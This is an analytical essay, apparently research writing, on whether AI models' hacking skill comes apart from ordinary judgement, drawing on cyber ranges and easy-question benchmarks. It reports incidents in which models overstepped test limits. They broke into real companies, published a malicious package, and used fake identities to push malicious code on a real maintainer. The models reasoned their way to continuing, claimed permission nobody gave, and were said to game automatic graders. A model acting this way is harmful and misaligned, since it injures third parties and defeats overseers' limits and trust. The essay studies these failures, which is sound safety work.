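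AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy simulation without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one GPT-6 Astra run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

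The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol probably makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was, since a model that cannot do one essential step fails the whole range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 separate hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), which is a large gain but a less abrupt one.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company's network. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that restrict cyber requests in public versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists others. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI turned off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates issued before September 2026. The network was small and had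 no cloud services or real users. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness or a bigger budget might have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. This is compatible with AISI's statement, which was about the models' skill rather than what that skill might achieve against defenders.

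Zero Energy also left out most of the work that calls for everyday discrimination. The models had no employees to deceive and no internet access, and AISI gave them their objective. The remaining work was mostly technical. The models formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This takes a lot of technical discrimination, but a model with no common sense about companies or people might have done just as well.

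### An exam made of easy questions

If GPT-6.2 Astra lacks some ordinary ability, a broad test of easy questions might reveal it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter in each word. In another, it sees some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Other questions test arithmetic, common sense and following instructions. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

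The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success across repeated tries was enough, they scored 100%. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of the question, the five averaged 85.8%. Even a small error rate can produce much of this drop. A model that is right 98% of the time will be right on all of four independent tries only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

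GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). So the model that solved Zero Energy every time was also the most dependable at easy questions. This is the opposite of a dissociation, as the deep view would predict. It supports that view only weakly, though, because it is a single case and OpenAI may have worked on both skills.

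GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors don't show that it lacks an ability either. It was inconsistent on roughly ten families but had some success on every one. Unless those successes were lucky guesses, the model could do the tasks, and its errors were failures of performance rather than competence.

The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues studied failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They kept only those that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable model. Models would presumably make far fewer errors on a random sample of easy questions.

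However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. Vision is therefore a more promising place to look for a missing ability.

### A gap in vision

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle. Failure this broad suggests a missing ability much more strongly than an occasional slip would, although a model that could enlarge parts of each picture might do better.

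GPT-5.5 was also one of the best models of its time at hacking. The Decoder reports that it completed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Claude Mythos Preview completed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, solved only three of the 85 puzzles.

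GPT-5.5 has excellent hacking results but is very poor at counting the regions in a picture, which people find easy. This shows that expert hacking doesn't require this kind of visual skill. It doesn't settle whether hacking requires common sense, because a model that can't count those regions may still know which companies exist.

The best models do well on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) compares people and models on spatial questions about images. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% correctly and people answered 87.2%. On questions about which objects are near something, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

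| Model | Hacking | Tasks most people find easy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | 92.4% for consistency on Humanity's First Exam, the top score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs | Did better than people on some spatial questions |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks | 10.6% on visual puzzles, where people averaged 96.1% |

Only GPT-6.2 Astra has a known score on both Zero Energy and Humanity's First Exam. The clear split between skills in the table comes from the older GPT-5.5, on a different pair of tests.

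### What an attack demands

Poor vision need not weaken an attacker much, because most hacking involves working with text. An attacker reads code, types commands and reads the output. Vision would matter more for operating a program that has only a graphical screen, or for sorting through stolen photographs.

Hacking also gives quick feedback, so a model can notice and correct many of its mistakes. In the exam of easy questions, Kelly and colleagues gave models no such feedback, no outside tools, and no second turn in which to correct an error such as a miscounted mug.

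The ADeLe project, whose name is short for "annotated demand levels", offers a more systematic way to compare what a task demands with what a model can do. It rates each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge and knowledge of several academic fields. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and 5 or more means that the demand is very high. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Among questions whose main difficulty lies on that scale,

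chance of success ≈ σ(s × (ability − demand))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s sets how steep it is.

Suppose that building a certain exploit has a demand of 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning, and that s is 2. A model with a reasoning ability of 5 and a spatial ability of 1 should succeed about 88% of the time. The same model should solve about 2% of puzzles with a spatial demand of 3. A single average of its abilities would predict both results poorly.

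Real tasks usually require several abilities at once, so ADeLe predicts success from all 18 ratings together. A program learns from a model's earlier answers which combinations of demands the model can meet, then estimates the model's chance of answering a new question correctly. The model's 18 abilities make up its capability profile. If a task doesn't require one of them, a weakness in that ability shouldn't lower the model's chance of success. But a profile describes a finished model, so it can't show whether a developer could have trained the strong skills without the weak ones.

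The same models do much worse at household tasks, which make different demands from hacking. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Yet no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The models also had persistent trouble with grasping.

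Some failures of this kind come from the software between the model and the machine. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded in all 10. A failed household task therefore may not show that the model lacks a skill, just as a failed hack may not if the harness is poor.

### Easy failures that would matter

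A well-known kind of trick question asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby repair shop to have a car fixed. Someone who answers "walk" has probably focused on the short distance and forgotten that the mechanic needs the car. Only four of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam cover common-sense and physical reasoning, so its high overall scores are weak evidence of how reliably current models answer questions like this one.

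Not knowing what a mechanic needs would hardly hinder a model attacking a router, but losing sight of the purpose could. An attacker looking for one set of documents, for example, might keep capturing machines that don't help it reach them. The GPT-6 models did not have this problem on Zero Energy, where they pursued one goal for many hours. But AISI had given them a precise goal, to recover one particular piece of data, and a program could check whether they had succeeded. A goal like "find whatever a competitor would pay most for" is much vaguer, and pursuing it takes some understanding of business.

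GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of being weak at this kind of judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward, which may not be what the user intended. His view is based partly on other users' reactions, not on a controlled test. If he is right, the model should be most effective as an attacker when someone else has turned a vague aim into a goal that a program can check.

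Results from ordinary work also suggest that success at hacking is a poor guide to success elsewhere. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten Zero Energy, scored about 21%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

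Performance can vary just as much within one line of work. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code is a kind of programming, which looks much closer to hacking than counting shapes does.

Freelance projects and research programming are hard for people too, so a model may fail at them only because they are harder than the hacking tasks it can do. These failures are weaker evidence of separate skills than GPT-5.5's failures on visual puzzles, but they matter more in practice because a long attack can involve similar work, such as deciding which of thousands of files are worth stealing.

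Small lapses would also matter more against active defenders, since any lapse could raise an alarm. The consistency that Kelly and colleagues measure would then be important, even though their questions have nothing to do with computers. The ability to follow a prohibition every time, such as never touching a certain machine, would be especially relevant. Zero Energy could not test this properly because nobody was watching for intrusions.

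By contrast, an attacker that doesn't realise its target is real may carry on just as effectively, so this failure endangers the target more than it hinders the attack.

### Gaps that close within months

GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on the simulated robot test, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about sixteen times that share. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months.

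Part of that last improvement may come from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, which targeted the weak spots of five models available in the spring of 2026. A later model with different weak spots would tend to score better on those questions, even if it was no better at easy questions in general. Models do seem to have different weak spots, since the six models mostly solved different puzzles among the 85 visual ones.

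A dissociation can therefore be real and still disappear within one or two generations of models. GPT-5.5 hacked at an expert level without being able to count regions, and this would remain evidence that the two skills are separate even if every later model could count regions perfectly. But defenders could no longer use it to judge what the newest attacker cannot do. They would have to test the newest model, and a newer one may replace it before the results are out.

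## Models that took the real internet for a test

Knowing whether a network is real is much more relevant to hacking than the easy questions in those exams were. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access to the real internet. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

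### What each model took to be real

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package and considered early on whether the public registry it had found was real. It reasoned that publishing to a real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections, although they were genuine. The year on the computers was also 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training text ends some time before its release, so the real date can look like the future. When 15 real systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

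Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model got stuck on the simulated target, found the real company and broke into it. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

The third, an unreleased research model, could not reach its target, so it looked for alternatives and broke into a company's web application. For most of the run it treated the machines it found as parts of the exercise. Then it noticed that one of them was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

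In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had believed what Anthropic told them, "arguably reasonably". The newest of the three was the only one to stop, which Anthropic cautiously took as a sign that more advanced models might respond better.

### The September revision

Anthropic withdrew much of this account in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A closer study found biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

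One of the two most important tests compared the working model's judgments with those of separate instances of Mythos 5, which were shown the working model's evidence one piece at a time. The separate instances judged 79% of the evidence to be real, compared with about 1% for the working model. In 72% of its actions, the working model described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether it was real.

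The 79% figure doesn't show by itself that Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones, because a model that called everything real would have scored 100%. Anthropic's other main test showed that the model did respond to the difference. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points in the record, after changing what the model had just seen so that it looked more clearly real or more clearly fake. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when it saw signs of a real system. When it saw signs of a fake one, it almost never wrote this.

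Mythos 5 still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of these replays, whichever signs it had seen. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet changed its behaviour. After that statement, it never published the package by the route it had planned, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, the same question led it to claim certainty 56% of the time and to stop or limit its actions only 7% of the time. Most people would check first if they saw a 5% chance that they were attacking a stranger. Mythos 5 was going ahead anyway, so even a correct estimate might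 not have prevented the attack.

Mythos 5 also became less likely over time to recognize that it might be causing real effects. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, the rate was near zero, even though the model had seen much more of the real internet.

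Reminders similarly became less effective as the model took more steps. A message restating the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% if the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. The translations sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

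### The other Claude models

The September analysis made the research model look less careful than it had in July. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake, and it always did so when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

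Earlier in the run, the research model had tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Some of the signs were misleading, such as replies that seemed to arrive impossibly fast. But separate instances of the model took 66% of the same evidence as signs of a real internet, while the working model had taken only 31% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When questioned later, it always admitted at least some bias.

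When asked whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. In 75% of answers, it also claimed permission to access the company's system, usually on the assumption that the organisers had arranged this. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Replays confirmed that its behaviour depended on permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years had almost no effect on how often the model acted against it (about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing.

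Opus 4.7 correctly judged that its target was real but did not correctly judge whether the owner had agreed to the attack, so situational discrimination has at least two parts.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine. It treated whatever it could reach as part of the exercise, though it never called its environment simulated. Only 1% of its written reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party.

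Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models and has already changed its view once about what they believed, so an outside review of the same records would be valuable. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to the records and to Anthropic's employees.

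### A test with the internet allowed

AISI had an incident of its own in late July 2026, while running seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, so these counts are a poor way to compare the models.

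That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so nobody had told the model that it was cut off from the real world.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model chose its targets because of coincidental matches with the test. One project's name matched a keyword from the exercise, which led the model to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI, but the model spent 34 hours on the attack, treating it as a way back into the simulated network.

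iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this attack for AISI by replaying it without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's record with a summary. The original summary used words such as "persona" for the real people involved, so the team made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

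With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task when asked directly. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. The team counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Adding a section that expressly told the model not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The 16 statements from Järviniemi and colleagues failed where Anthropic's single line had worked. Anthropic's line was part of the latest text the model had read, and Anthropic followed the model for only a few steps. Järviniemi and colleagues put their statements in a summary of past work and followed the model for up to 50 turns, starting when it was about to submit the malicious code. These differences probably explain much of the contrast if information loses its effect as quickly as Anthropic's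 reminders did.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, often continued the attack in replays where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the team asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such files. Models again cited the year 2026 as evidence. Mythos 5 even argued that independent websites agreeing on the date indicated a high-quality simulation, although one would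 expect the same agreement on the real internet.

Every bad argument the team found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. But the team already knew that the maintainer was real when it listed these arguments, which would have made bad arguments for the false conclusion easier to spot. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general weakness in reasoning is an unlikely cause.

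Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models given the same information. The comparison slightly favours the other models because the record contained Mythos 5's own earlier steps, and a model may be more inclined to continue a plan it would have made itself.

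### Could the models not tell?

The models' mistake is hard to explain as an inability to tell a real system from a simulated one. If Mythos 5 lacked that ability, it should have done badly even when Anthropic asked it about one output at a time, but it did not. Clearer signs of reality also should not have changed what it wrote, but they did, and its answers got worse as the evidence of reality grew.

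Models were far from perfect at telling simulations from reality. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. In their written reasoning, all but GPT-6 Astra called online services real more often than they called them simulated. Mythos 5 could therefore mistake a simulation for reality as well as the reverse.

Inability better explains the research model's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. The research model tried, running experiments and weighing the results at length, but still reached the wrong conclusion in three replays out of four. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence, it judged correctly and left the real targets alone. It seems to have had some ability to recognise the real internet, but too little to handle mixed evidence reliably while looking for a way to finish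 its task.

### Had their operators misled them?

Another explanation is that the models reasoned sensibly from false information. In that case, they would start with the wrong belief, give it up as contrary evidence arrived, and behave well when not misled.

A short calculation shows how much evidence this should take. Suppose a model trusts its operator enough to put the odds at 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation. It then sees n independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet become

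odds = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

The odds are slightly better than even after seven signs and about 10 to 1 after ten. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and its separate instances judged most of the outputs to be real.

In practice, however, the signs are rarely independent. A perfect copy of the internet would show every sign of reality that the real one does, so none of those signs can change the odds that a model is in a copy. The research model's belief in a complete replica worked much like this. But copying the whole internet for one hacking exercise would take an extraordinary effort, so the model should have assigned that possibility a very low probability from the start.

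False information also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a target it had identified as real, or why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than other models that had the same record. It doesn't explain the AISI incident either, since internet access was allowed there.

Misleading instructions contributed to this behavior. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly defined the limits of the exercise. AISI found that some of its own instructions had mistakenly led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Yet the model also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions. Misinformation therefore explains why the models first went wrong much better than it explains why they continued.

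### Did they reason towards carrying on?

If the models could tell the real internet from a test but their reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, they should judge more accurately when nothing depends on the answer, and their mistakes should mostly be ones that let them continue. Training them to accept failure should also reduce this bias, even if it teaches them nothing about recognising networks.

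The results for Mythos 5 fit all of this well. Separate instances that had no task to finish interpreted the evidence far more accurately, and Mythos 5's bad arguments favored the convenient conclusion. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received more alignment exercises. Some of these exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model for giving up. On a 1-to-10 scale for the severity of biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

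The cause of the bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in its training runs, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. Anthropic also suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Training that seldom rewards models for telling simulations from the real world would probably have this effect.

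Biased reasoning need not involve anything like a motive. A language model continues the text in front of it, and after hundreds of steps that treat the internet as fake, another such step may be the most likely continuation. The fading of Anthropic's reminders fits this explanation. Whether a motive was involved makes little difference to whether hacking and situational discrimination are separable, because either way Mythos 5 had an ability that it did not use.

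### Skill and judgement in the same attack

A clear dissociation would require a system that can carry out advanced attacks but truly cannot make some basic distinction. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July offer little evidence of advanced attacks, since the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The most advanced attack among all these test incidents was carried out by OpenAI's models and prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used previously unknown software flaws and correctly inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test.

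| Case | Attack | Judged correctly | Misjudged or disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Used a password it had found | That its original target was out of reach | Who owned the machines it attacked |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Basic | That the company was real | Whether it had permission |
| Research model (Anthropic) | Basic | That the company was real, but only late in the run | Whether the internet was real |
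| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Basic but very persistent | Most of the evidence, when shown it piece by piece | Whether the internet was real |
| Mythos 5 (AISI) | Long and elaborate deception, which failed | That GitHub was real | Whether the developers were real and connected to the test |
| OpenAI's models | Previously unknown flaws | Where the answers might be | That the company was not part of the test |

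The most sophisticated attack in the table was also guided by the most accurate picture of the outside world. One case can't show that sophistication and accuracy go together, but the other cases suggest why an attacker needs an accurate picture. Opus 4.7 searched a real company's user records for a flag that was never there. Mythos 5 published a package that gave it access to a security company unrelated to its target. At AISI, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours on developers whose software could not have led it to the flag.

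An attacker can break into a machine even if it misjudges whether the machine is real. But if it is wrong about who owns the machine, or how the machine relates to the target, the break-in may bring it no closer to its objective. Situational discrimination therefore matters more to a whole cyber operation than to any single step.

The two halves of a dissociation can appear in different incidents, because the question is what a system can do. Mythos 5 has shown elsewhere that it can build difficult exploits, so its basic methods in the incident at Anthropic do not count against its skill. But it does not show a dissociation, because it could recognise the real internet when asked. The research model comes closer to a dissociation. Anthropic expects its capabilities to be similar to those of Mythos 5, and the model misjudged the internet even after careful tests. But it too could recognise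 a real system when the evidence was clear enough, so it had a weak ability rather than none.

GPT-6 Astra may combine great hacking skill with an unusually good ability to tell simulations from real systems. It solved Zero Energy, and in AISI's 100 simulated exercises it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated. No other model did so in more than 24%. It still tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. A model that suspects a simulation everywhere would also score well on simulated exercises, so only a matching set of responses from real systems could show whether GPT-6 Astra can tell the difference.
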